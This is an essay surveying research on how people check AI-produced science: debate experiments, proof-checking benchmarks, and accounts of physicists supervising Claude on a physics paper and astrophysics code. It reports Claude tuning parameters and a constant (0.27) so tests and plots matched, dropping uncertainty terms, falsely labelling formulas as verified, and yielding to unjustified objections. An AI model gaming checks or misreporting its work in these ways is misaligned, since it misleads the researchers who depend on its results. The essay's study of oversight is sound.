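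Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 60% without them. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive but fell when a single adviser was, because persuasiveness helped the adviser most when it was defending a wrong answer. Training models on approval also makes them more persuasive, so these results support the main argument for debate.

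Later experiments used claims that the judges already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two debaters or a single adviser, all versions of GPT-4o. The adviser argued for the wrong side about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

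In the published counts, judges ended up agreeing with the single adviser in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, judges gave up that answer about half the time. Pathologists in the lung trial gave up 35% of their right diagnoses after seeing wrong predictions, even though they saw only a prediction and not an argument tailored to their questions.

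*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest human study of debate. In it, 507 non-experts judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and adviser. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser.

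The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half of the time. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The final difference between the groups, about nine points, could easily be due to chance. The study shows that debate can correct some false beliefs, but reading a debate did not make these people dependable judges.

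Carro and colleagues combined people's judgements after the debate in a vote that gave confident voters more weight. Group accuracy reached 65.3%, higher than the accuracy of individual judgements. Discussing the debate with other people did not significantly improve accuracy. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence were also more accurate than judges overall, at 75%, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Confidence was a better sign of correctness here than in the pathology studies, perhaps because these judges had read arguments on both sides.

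Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. According to a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which Carro's paper cites, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Critics can also learn to mislead. In a second version of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic and rewarded it when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and held up as training continued. A model trained on the right answers peaked at 77.3%. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and got the judge to reject almost every solution, because the judge favoured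 longer objections. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a complicated error.

People in the human studies had an easier task than most research reviewers in one important way, because one of the two statements was always true and, in a debate, somebody always defended it. A referee reading an AI-written proof doesn't know whether it contains an error, and if the critic misses the error too, the referee has no opposing argument to consider.

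### How well models find errors on their own

A critic that finds few errors gives the reviewer little help, so researchers also test models without people. In SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of errors in published papers, the best model found 21.1% of the errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors that researchers had inserted into papers. Models have clearly improved, but the two figures don't measure how much, because an inserted error may be easier to find than one that the original authors and referees missed.

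The main evidence on proofs comes from VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians with PhD-level training checked in full. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each proof was valid and why. They deliberately kept plausible proofs on which an AI checker gave conflicting verdicts when run repeatedly, so the set is harder than a random sample.

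| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

The benchmark's main score combines the share of valid proofs accepted with the share of invalid proofs rejected, and gives credit only when the model's reasons agree with the experts'. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, with 65.1 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 64.9. These were leading models in July 2026, and newer ones may do better.

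The reasons for a rejection matter to a person who has to object to the proof. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections it did not correctly explain the error. The proof's author could refute such an objection and wrongly conclude that the proof was valid. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious mistake.

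Models that were better at writing proofs were not much better at checking them overall. On the 31 problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.21. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.78, but some also rejected more of the valid ones. Both correlations are rough estimates because they come from only 11 models and 31 problems.

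Specialised training helped. Kong, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs held out of training, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and 20.6% of the valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 36.8% for GPT-5.5. This comparison does not take into account whether the models' reasons were sound, so the trained checker's combined score of 82.1 is not comparable with the 65.1 above.

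Running the trained checker again mostly repeats its earlier judgements, including its mistakes. A single run accepted 23% of the invalid proofs, and all eight runs accepted the same 15%. If the runs had made their mistakes independently, all eight would almost never have accepted the same invalid proof.

Different models have less in common. The models in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* together found 83.3% of the inserted errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 found alone. This is a reason to have several models check each other's work, as one physicist did while supervising Claude. In the same study, AI reviewers concentrated on technical details, while human reviewers wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty and overall contribution. AI tools in peer review may therefore be more useful alongside human referees than in place of them.

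### Experts with more time

We may learn little about experts from crowd workers who have a few minutes and little at stake. Irons and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that professional data curators might be less willing to accept a model's explanation. Wen and colleagues' reading task gives the objection some support. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied its correct answers, so people with enough time could answer the questions that misled hurried evaluators.

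The reviewers in the experiment by McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program, but they still caught fewer inserted bugs than the models. McAleese and colleagues gave three main reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. More time or better incentives might lead reviewers to write more comments, but a reviewer who doesn't know the library needs a different kind of help.

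Experts also miss errors in their own fields. The radiologists and pathologists in the medical experiments accepted most of the wrong advice they saw. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist noted that an AI reviewer was the only reviewer to question a contradiction in how a paper described its device.

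None of these studies measured how many errors leading specialists catch when they have weeks to examine a result. VerifierBench comes closest to using such people, but it treats their verdicts as ground truth, so it cannot measure how often the specialists are wrong.

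## A physicist who supervised Claude through a paper

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. Unlike the reviewers in the experiments, he was an expert on the subject and could tell the model to redo its work. Schwartz described the project in *Vibe physics: The AI grad student*, an essay published in March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The essay is one supervisor's account of one paper, and it can include only the errors he noticed.

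### The problem and the rules

Schwartz chose the kind of problem he would give to a second-year graduate student. The methods already existed, he could check every step, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself. He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then tested whether a longer series of prompts could get Claude to do it.

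He gave instructions to Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs. He did not let himself edit the files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini, two competing models, if he had directed them only with text prompts too.

The problem concerns the spray of particles that comes out when an electron and a positron collide. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with three numbers, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, which add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions. They combine these into the C-parameter:

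$$C = 3(\lambda_1\lambda_2+\lambda_2\lambda_3+\lambda_3\lambda_1)$$

$C$ is 0 if all the particles travel along one line and 1 if they spread out evenly. When only three particles come out, their momenta must balance, so they lie in one plane. One of the $\lambda$s is then zero, and $C$ cannot exceed $3\times\frac12\times\frac12=\frac34$. A higher value requires at least one more particle, travelling out of the plane.

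The simplest approximation therefore predicts that the distribution of $C$ drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation goes to infinity just above that point. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder. To get a sensible prediction there, they have to add up the terms that cause the infinity from every order of approximation, a method called resummation.

The calculation starts from a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into one part for the initial high-energy process, three for the jets (narrow sprays of particles), and one for low-energy or "soft" radiation. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), needed jet and soft functions that nobody had published.

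Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drew up a plan, and Schwartz had the models merge them into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved its results for each task in a separate file to look up later. After finishing seven of the 14 tasks in the first stage, it said it was ready for the second. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The draft soon looked professional, and its plots matched expectations, but Schwartz had not yet read it closely.

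The paper came out in early January, after 110 drafts. According to figures Anthropic published with the essay, the project involved 51,248 messages and about 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. Schwartz would have had to read a message about every four seconds to get through them all in that time, so he must have been selective about what he checked.

### How the errors came to light

Claude found some errors by comparing its own documents. Before each new section of the paper, Schwartz told it to go through the task files one by one, and it often found formulas in the draft that differed from its notes. A supervisor needs to know little physics to request this check, but the check cannot detect a mistake that is in both the notes and the draft.

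Schwartz found other errors because something looked wrong to him. When he questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". Looking further, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the causes of the mismatches. A plot of theory against simulation tests the theory only if nobody adjusts the theory to fit, so the good agreement in these plots was weak evidence that the theory was right. Someone without his knowledge could hardly have known to question that term, because the finished paper also contains a legitimate logarithm of 3, which comes from the 120° angles between the jets.

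After a few days of corrections, Claude found no more mistakes when Schwartz asked it to check. It then produced a plot with an uncertainty band, which shows how far the prediction moves when physicists vary certain arbitrary choices in the calculation. Schwartz had asked for hard, jet and soft variations. Claude had dropped the hard variations because they were too large, then smoothed the curve. Omitting a large source of uncertainty makes a prediction look more precise than it is. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

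Claude also wrote documents that supposedly verified its formulas but contained coefficients that were not in the paper. Anyone who compared the documents with the paper could have discovered this, but a supervisor who saw only the word "verified" would have missed it. Another time, Claude had simplified a formula in the code so that it automatically gave the expected answer in one special case. A test of that case would pass even if the rest of the formula was wrong. Finding the problem took hours of debugging.

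The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem at first. He then needed hours to confirm that the formula was the cause.

Later evidence suggests that errors in setting up a problem are common. *PhysElite* (2026) classified 100 wrong answers by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to physics olympiad problems. About two thirds came from misunderstanding the situation, applying the wrong physical law or misreading the geometry. Algebraic mistakes accounted for 18% and purely numerical ones for 6%. Rechecking the algebra would miss most of these errors, because the algebra can be correct even when the problem is set up incorrectly.

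### Cross-checks that an expert can name

Claude could carry out the field's standard checks but did not know which ones to use. When Schwartz named one, Claude did it in about five minutes. He estimates that a student who had never done these checks might need two weeks for each. Every check revealed errors in the equations or the code.

One of the checks uses a reference energy that appears in each part of the factorization formula. Physicists choose its value for convenience, and the choice cannot affect what happens in a real collision, so its effects must cancel in the combined formula. If they do not cancel, at least one part is wrong. An error in a term that does not involve the reference energy would pass this check.

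Another check is to expand the resummed formula and compare it with results from direct calculation. For example, in discussing earlier work by Catani and Webber, the paper gives the terms that diverge just above the shoulder as

$$aL^2+\left(b+2a\ln\tfrac83\right)L,\qquad L=\ln\left(C-\tfrac34\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are known constants. Its own result is $a\ell^2+b\ell$, where $\ell=\ln\left[\tfrac83\left(C-\tfrac34\right)\right]$. The two seem to disagree, because the second has no term with $\ln\frac83$. But $\ell=L+\ln\frac83$, and substituting this gives

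$$a\ell^2+b\ell = aL^2+\left(b+2a\ln\tfrac83\right)L+\text{constant}$$

The constant does not diverge, so the two expressions agree. Someone who confused the two ways of measuring distance from the shoulder would get the squared term right and the next one wrong. Claude was prone to this kind of mistake. Schwartz reports that it kept going back to textbook conventions even after he made it write down the ones they were using. *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026) reports that a mathematician who used Claude Opus 4.6 also had to step in over differing conventions.

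Schwartz also asked the same question repeatedly, because Claude tended to stop after finding one error. He recommends repeating "Check again" until the model finds nothing new. This removes errors that the model can recognise but sometimes overlooks. It cannot show that no errors remain, since Claude had already stopped finding mistakes while the factorization formula was still wrong. In his blog post *Make No Mistakes*, Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, compares such checking to students rereading their answers in a language exam. He points out that students may miss the same mistakes each time, and that with too many checks they start to "correct" answers that were right.

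Other models could find some of the errors Claude missed. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. GPT also solved the hardest integral. Schwartz treated agreement among all three models as a good sign, but still found a few places where all three had missed terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities from the calculation, which left a stray logarithm of $4\pi$.

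*MedPhysBench* (2026) tested newer models on a similar omission, using radiotherapy calculations that left out a correction for distance from the radiation source. Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing correction in all 20 faulty worksheets. But when it checked a colleague's result, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong results and objected to 6 correct ones, although it had applied the correction in all its own calculations. This suggests that setting out the steps for the checker, as Schwartz did, may help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 20 wrong results. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which always left out the correction in its own calculations, accepted all 20 and objected to 19 of the correct ones. Several models that all left out the correction would have agreed with one another on the wrong results.

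*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a case study of one person using AI to build physics simulations, recommends independently estimating every numerical parameter when working with GPT. For Claude, it recommends comparing the equations with published sources term by term, rather than asking the model whether they are complete. The evidence comes from a single application, so the differences between the models may not hold elsewhere.

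### Objecting to a model that tends to agree

Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude to think deeply about something, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. If a model gives in to both sound and unsound objections, its agreement is no evidence that an objection was sound. The person objecting also risks replacing a correct result with their own mistake.

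Schwartz could confirm some of Claude's admissions himself, such as by counting the tasks when Claude agreed that the first stage had 14 and not seven. The soft radiation calculation needed more work. Claude's draft claimed, without deriving it, that a soft particle raises $C$ in proportion to its energy. When Schwartz told Claude to start again from first principles, Claude found that the increase depends on the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane of the jets.

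The definition of $C$ provides a test of the new answer that doesn't rely on Claude's admission. If a soft particle travels in the same plane as the three jets, one of the $\lambda$s is still zero, so $C$ cannot rise above 3/4. A formula that depends only on the particle's energy predicts that $C$ does rise above 3/4, so it must be wrong. The new formula gives no increase for such a particle. This test rules out the old formula but doesn't confirm every detail of the new one, such as the number in front.

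General requests to look for mistakes had stopped working by the time Schwartz told Claude, "Your collinear sector is wrong," referring to the part of the factorization formula that describes the jets. He told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, and it then corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it. Because Schwartz had identified the faulty part and said how to fix it, Claude no longer had to find the error and only had to do a calculation that was within its abilities. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a coding agent redesigned its program only after the physicist named a missing physical effect.

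A specific objection is also riskier if it is wrong, because a compliant model may rebuild the paper around it. Schwartz spent hours confirming his diagnosis before giving it to Claude. A supervisor with less time could first ask the model for a test whose result would depend on whether the objection was right, or deliberately raise a false objection to see whether the model accepts it.

Schwartz also tried to prevent unsupported steps with written instructions. He banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" when Claude used them to skip a derivation, and told it to show the calculation or say "I don't know". He reports that such instructions helped a little, but that Claude's claims to have verified its work remained unreliable.

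### Speed and expertise

Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. Finishing it with Claude in two weeks was about 6 to 11 times faster than his estimate for working alone, which roughly fits his claim of a tenfold gain. He had no comparison project to test these estimates against. In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), the physicist Douglas Natelson notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased" and that he ends an essay on Anthropic's website by recommending a paid subscription. Even if the gain is much smaller than Schwartz thinks, it could still be substantial.

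Schwartz concludes that Claude worked at the level of a second-year graduate student and that he needed expertise in the field to judge its accuracy. The astrophysicist Minas Karamanis goes further in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), arguing that "the supervision is the physics". In Karamanis's view, Schwartz knew what the answer should look like and which checks to demand because he had done similar calculations for decades. Karamanis thinks a beginner supervising the same project would have produced a wrong paper without knowing it.

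Nobody repeated the project with a beginner, but the record supports much of this argument. Claude's own checks did not catch the factorization error, and Schwartz also missed it at first. The models did do some of the physics. Claude derived the new jet function once it knew that one was needed, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had not. Schwartz chose the problem, diagnosed the error and judged when to believe a result. Anthropic also reports, from Claude Code usage data, that success depends on how well users understand the problem rather than on whether they have coding training. That finding is consistent with Karamanis's view, but it covers many kinds of work and does not show how often users missed errors.

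Karamanis expects better models to extend the range of problems a supervised system can tackle, but he thinks the supervisor will still need to understand the physics. Schwartz expects that need to fade. He predicted in a talk that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, and suggested that people may be incapable of understanding some of physics (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*). If he is right, supervisors will eventually be unable to do what Schwartz did with the factorization formula. His project cannot settle the disagreement, because he chose a problem he could solve without AI.

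### Physicists with newer models

Later models have made some of these complaints out of date. In May 2026, the physicist Jacques Distler tried Claude Opus 4.7 and was only moderately impressed by its physics, though pleased that it had once admitted not knowing an answer. In a comment below his post *Code* (2026), he added that his colleague Andreas Karch had been trying to get Claude to evaluate some Feynman diagrams, a routine calculation in particle physics, and the results were "nothing short of hopeless". Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that by November, Karch was running AI agents around the clock.

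A model's proof can also be wrong but useful. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck for a decade on a problem about how disordered materials become rigid, according to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*. Lee (2026) reported in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that Claude's first proof contained many errors. Parisi and Zamponi saw promise in its approach and developed it into a surprisingly simple solution. A reviewer asked only to accept or reject the proof would have been right to reject it, but might have lost the idea.

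In August, Claude completed a much longer calculation with almost no supervision. Earlier that month, von Hippel had challenged AI companies to compute a particle-scattering formula to "nine loops", one level of precision beyond the human record. Von Hippel (2026) reported in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Anthropic met the challenge within about a month. Zhang (2026) wrote in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that the researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 one prompt describing the problem and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, which agreed on more than 100,000 coefficients, and the physicist Lance Dixon verified the result.

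Von Hippel's project differed from Schwartz's in both the model and the problem. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel says the problem had a clear recipe, set out over several papers, and happened to be particularly easy to verify. He also doubts that a model could have solved it six months earlier. Anthropic paid him for the guest post on its website, but he says the payment did not change his conclusions.

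*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign of progress on well-defined calculations. It collects 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly without hints, for under $3 per problem on average. Chandra and colleagues still think that research needs human experts, because someone has to construct theories, choose good questions and turn them into calculations before there is an answer to check.

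Astra's score at first appeared to be nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans reports that when the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it argued, correctly, that the humans had made the mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 had tended to give in to Schwartz, whereas Astra kept its answers even when experts' solutions appeared to contradict them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Astra would respond to an expert who argued with it for hours. The results also show that ground truth written by experts can contain errors, and that people need to examine a model's reasons when it refuses to back down.

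Karch had written one of the faulty solutions. He now gives Astra one of his old papers a day to check, and says it comments on nearly every one. Such comments need checking too. In November, a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of them were the AI's own mistakes, which experts spotted quickly. An astrophysicist who looked at the first claim on the list judged that the paper was perhaps generous in saying its simulations matched observations, but that its evidence supported the statement.

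## An astrophysics program that passed its tests for the wrong reasons

Rewriting an existing scientific program should be easier to supervise than a new calculation like Schwartz's, because the old program already gives the right answers. In April 2026 Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code on such a rewrite. It took 12 working days and 57 sessions, using both Sonnet and Opus models from Anthropic. Nguyen published the record in May as *Physics Is All You Need?*.

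The new program, CLAX-PT, predicts how galaxies cluster. Cosmologists describe clustering with a power spectrum, which gives the strength of clustering at each scale, and they compare predicted and observed spectra to estimate quantities such as the amount of matter in the universe. A 1% error in the prediction can bias those estimates. An established program, CLASS-PT, already made these predictions. Nguyen wanted a version that could also calculate how each prediction changes when an input changes, which makes fitting the theory to data much faster.

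### Oracle tests

An oracle test gives the new program and a trusted reference program the same input and compares their outputs. It can expose mistakes that leave no other trace. In a nuclear-physics example from *FUSION* (2026), an AI assistant used the wrong convention in an input file, which made every radius 22% too large. The program still ran, printed a smooth curve and gave no warning.

Nguyen adapted the method from a project at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The oracle was GCC, a standard compiler. Carlini's test compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC and the remaining files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files that Claude's compiler had handled, so the agents could find bugs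 without human help. The finished compiler could build Linux.

Nguyen argues that oracle tests are enough for a compiler, because only its behaviour matters. But Carlini warned that unless the tests are nearly perfect, Claude will "solve the wrong problem". Claude failed to write a component that Linux needs to start on some machines, so its compiler called GCC for that part. The compiler would still have passed a test that checked only whether Linux started.

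The method had also worked in cosmology. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write the program that CLAX-PT builds on. Mishra-Sharma was not an expert in the subject, but within days the program's main outputs agreed with those of the reference program to within 1%. The agreement did not hold under all conditions, and for a while Claude had tested the program with only one set of cosmological parameters. Claude also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

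### Fifteen documented problems

Nguyen documented 15 problems and reports that Claude solved ten alone. In one, Claude had stored a matrix by rows where the reference stored it by columns. In another, it had spaced a grid of points evenly instead of logarithmically. Each time, a test showed a discrepancy, and Claude compared intermediate results until it found where the two programs diverged. It then copied the reference's method correctly.

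Nguyen helped solve two more sooner by noticing that results were the wrong size. One error multiplied several outputs by $h^3$, where $h$ is a measure of the universe's expansion rate, about 0.67. This shrank them to about 30% of their correct values but left the shapes of the curves unchanged, so comparing shapes could not reveal the error.

The other three needed a physicist's judgement. Nguyen had to redesign part of the program, reject a constant that Claude had tuned to pass the tests, and identify the formula that should replace it. Nguyen writes that in these cases Claude reduced the error and acted as if it had removed the cause. Only the tuned constant escaped the oracle tests, although all three problems did according to the paper's abstract. The tests had flagged the faulty design all along, but they could not show Claude where the fault was, because no single line of code was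 wrong.

The total of ten is uncertain. The paper's table labels 11 problems as solved by Claude alone, but these include Claude's introduction of the tuned constant and a change to how one test measured errors. Without those two, Claude repaired nine faults in the program. The table also counts rejecting the constant and finding the right formula as one event, while the main text counts them as two. Nguyen accepts any total from 13 to 15. Ten out of 15 is not a success rate, although Claude fixed most of the copying and convention errors on any of these counts.

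### Thirty-three sessions on a design that could not work

Galaxy surveys infer distances from redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light. A galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes its redshift, so the map is distorted along the line of sight. Six of CLAX-PT's nine outputs, called multipoles, describe how clustering depends on direction in this distorted map. After 24 sessions, the other three outputs, which don't include the distortion, matched the reference to within 1%, but the multipoles were wrong by 8% to 86%.

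The trouble came from a ripple that sound waves in the early universe left in the power spectrum. Matter has moved since then and blurred the ripple, so the program multiplies it by a damping factor, $e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}$, where $k$ is larger for smaller scales and $\Sigma^2$ sets the amount of blurring. In the distorted map, the blurring is stronger along the line of sight:

$$\Sigma^2(\mu)=\left[1+f(2+f)\mu^2\right]\sigma_v^2+f^2\mu^2(\mu^2-1)\,\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$$

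Here $\mu$ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, $f$ is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how far matter has moved. The formula gives $\sigma_v^2$ across the line of sight and $(1+f)^2\sigma_v^2$ along it. The second value is nearly three times the first for the period of cosmic history in Nguyen's tests, when $f$ was about 0.7.

Claude's design applied the same damping in every direction and used matrices computed in advance for each multipole. For 33 sessions, Claude adjusted coefficients, added terms and compared matrix entries with the reference. Each change improved one multipole and made another worse, and no set of coefficients could have corrected all six.

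Claude had the information it needed from its first sessions, when it found that CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, one with uniform damping and one with damping that depends on direction. It reasonably chose the simpler one but never revisited that choice. The formula was not new either. *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum* (Kobayashi and Akitsu, 2026) uses it in a program for the same calculation and credits it to earlier work.

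Nguyen first tried a general prompt, telling Claude that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and asking whether the matrices could represent the physics at all. Claude reaffirmed its design and went back to adjusting coefficients. Nguyen then explained that the damping depends on direction, and proposed computing the spectrum at a series of angles and combining the results numerically. Claude wrote the new version in one session. The errors fell to between 1% and 2%, with four of the six multipoles below 1%.

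The general prompt added little to what the failing tests had already shown. The physical concept gave Claude a specific property to look for, which its design plainly lacked. However, Nguyen also supplied the outline of the new design, so the concept alone may not have been enough. Nguyen did not try simply pointing Claude back to the other version in CLASS-PT. That would have been a useful comparison, because a supervisor who knew much less physics could have given the same pointer.

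### The constant 0.27

After the redesign, two of the nine outputs were still wrong by 1% to 2% near the ripple. Claude traced the problem to the simplest part of the prediction, which adds a smooth spectrum to the damped ripple:

$$P=P_{\rm smooth}+e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}\left(1+k^2\Sigma^2\right)P_{\rm ripple}$$

Claude multiplied the correction in brackets by a constant, $\alpha$, and tried values between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.27$, all nine outputs came within 1% of the reference, and Claude saved the change as a fix.

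Nguyen asked what $\alpha$ corresponded to in the theory, or whether Claude had copied it from CLASS-PT. Claude confirmed that it had no derivation or source for $\alpha$. Kobayashi and Akitsu give the same correction without this multiplier. The error was that this part of the program still used uniform damping. Moving it into the new calculation took three lines of code. All nine outputs then passed without a tuned constant, and the value 0.27 was removed after 50 minutes in the program.

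An invented example shows how a constant like this can pass a test. Suppose a program should calculate $(1+f)^2$, which equals $1+2f+f^2$, but the programmer left out the $f^2$. The only test uses $f=0.5$, where the reference gives 2.25 and the program gives 2.00. The programmer raises the 2 in $2f$ until the test passes, at 2.5, instead of looking for the missing term.

| $f$ | Reference, $(1+f)^2$ | Tuned program, $1+2.5f$ | Error |
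|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 4.2% too high |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | none |
| 0.52 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 0.5% too low |
| 0.80 | 3.24 | 3.00 | 7.4% too low |

The correct multiplier is $2+f$, which happens to equal 2.5 at the test point. A second test at $f=0.52$ would also pass with a 1% tolerance, so extra tests help only if their inputs are far enough apart.

Claude's constant appeared to have more support because a single number brought nine curves within 1% of the reference at hundreds of scales, but seven of them had passed without it and the other two were nearly right. Nguyen expects 0.27 to give wrong predictions for other cosmological parameters, as the theory implies, but does not report how large the errors would be.

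### What the supervision practices caught

*Physics Is All You Need?* credits testing at varied parameter values, keeping a log shared by all sessions, and banning "fudge factors" (unexplained numerical corrections). The paper's details support these practices less strongly than its abstract does.

The project included tests with varied parameters from the start, but they did not catch 0.27. Nguyen also describes setting $\alpha$ to zero, which pushed some errors above 1% and showed that the result depended on the constant. Setting a legitimate constant to zero would cause errors too, so asking where the number came from was more informative.

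The log kept Claude from repeating fixes that had already failed. It did not reveal the 33-session stall, because every entry recorded a new and sensible attempt. Nguyen now recommends calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have brought someone in at about session 30. Applying this rule takes no knowledge of physics, though someone would still have to diagnose the problem.

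Claude technically complied with the ban on fudge factors by describing $\alpha$ as a free parameter in an existing formula. The theory does contain legitimate free parameters, each of which stands for a specific physical effect. A stricter rule could require a derivation or a source for every constant. Claude answered honestly when Nguyen asked for one, but a supervisor could not always rely on its honesty, since Claude had given Schwartz documents in which it falsely claimed to have verified its formulas.

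*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) recommends deliberately breaking the code, for example by reversing a "less than" sign, and checking that at least one test fails. This is a good way to find parts of a program that the tests don't cover. It would probably not have exposed 0.27, because the tests did respond when Nguyen changed that number.

### Correct outputs from the wrong code

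Code in a larger project passed oracle tests for other wrong reasons. Bovy (2026), in *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, describes how Claude extended a widely used program that models the motion of stars in galaxies. Claude wrote nearly all of the new code between June and October 2026. The new code had to give the same answers as the old code, run on graphics processors and calculate derivatives.

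The astronomer Bovy and Claude tracked where the calculations took place and found that in 220 tests, or 5.3%, the old code had done work that the new code should have done. The answers were right, but they didn't show that the new code worked. A separate check found nine groups of derivatives that were wrong without any error message, some by a factor of up to 45.

The comparison also exposed errors in the old program, which served as the reference. Forty of the project's changes fixed faults in it, including a wrong sign that a standard check could not detect. An agent whose only goal was to match the old program would have had to copy such faults.

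Oracle tests were still very useful. While Bovy was away for two weeks, Claude worked alone and cut one list of failing tests from 100 to 15 in three days. Bovy attributes this to a clear, limited and verifiable goal, and thinks decisions about what to build would have been much harder to leave unsupervised. Bovy accepted the finished code only after many kinds of checks and a personal review.

### Supervision and model capability

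Nguyen's central claim is that the supervision protocol, more than the model's capability, determined whether the program could be trusted. Claude did need help. It made no lasting progress on the multipoles in 33 sessions, then solved most of the problem in one session after Nguyen intervened. But Nguyen's knowledge of the physics seems to have mattered more than the written protocol, which was in force throughout the stall and did not stop Claude from saving the 0.27 fix.

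The project had no control condition. Testing the claim would require giving different models the same supervision and the same model different kinds of supervision. Nguyen used both Sonnet and Opus but did not compare them.

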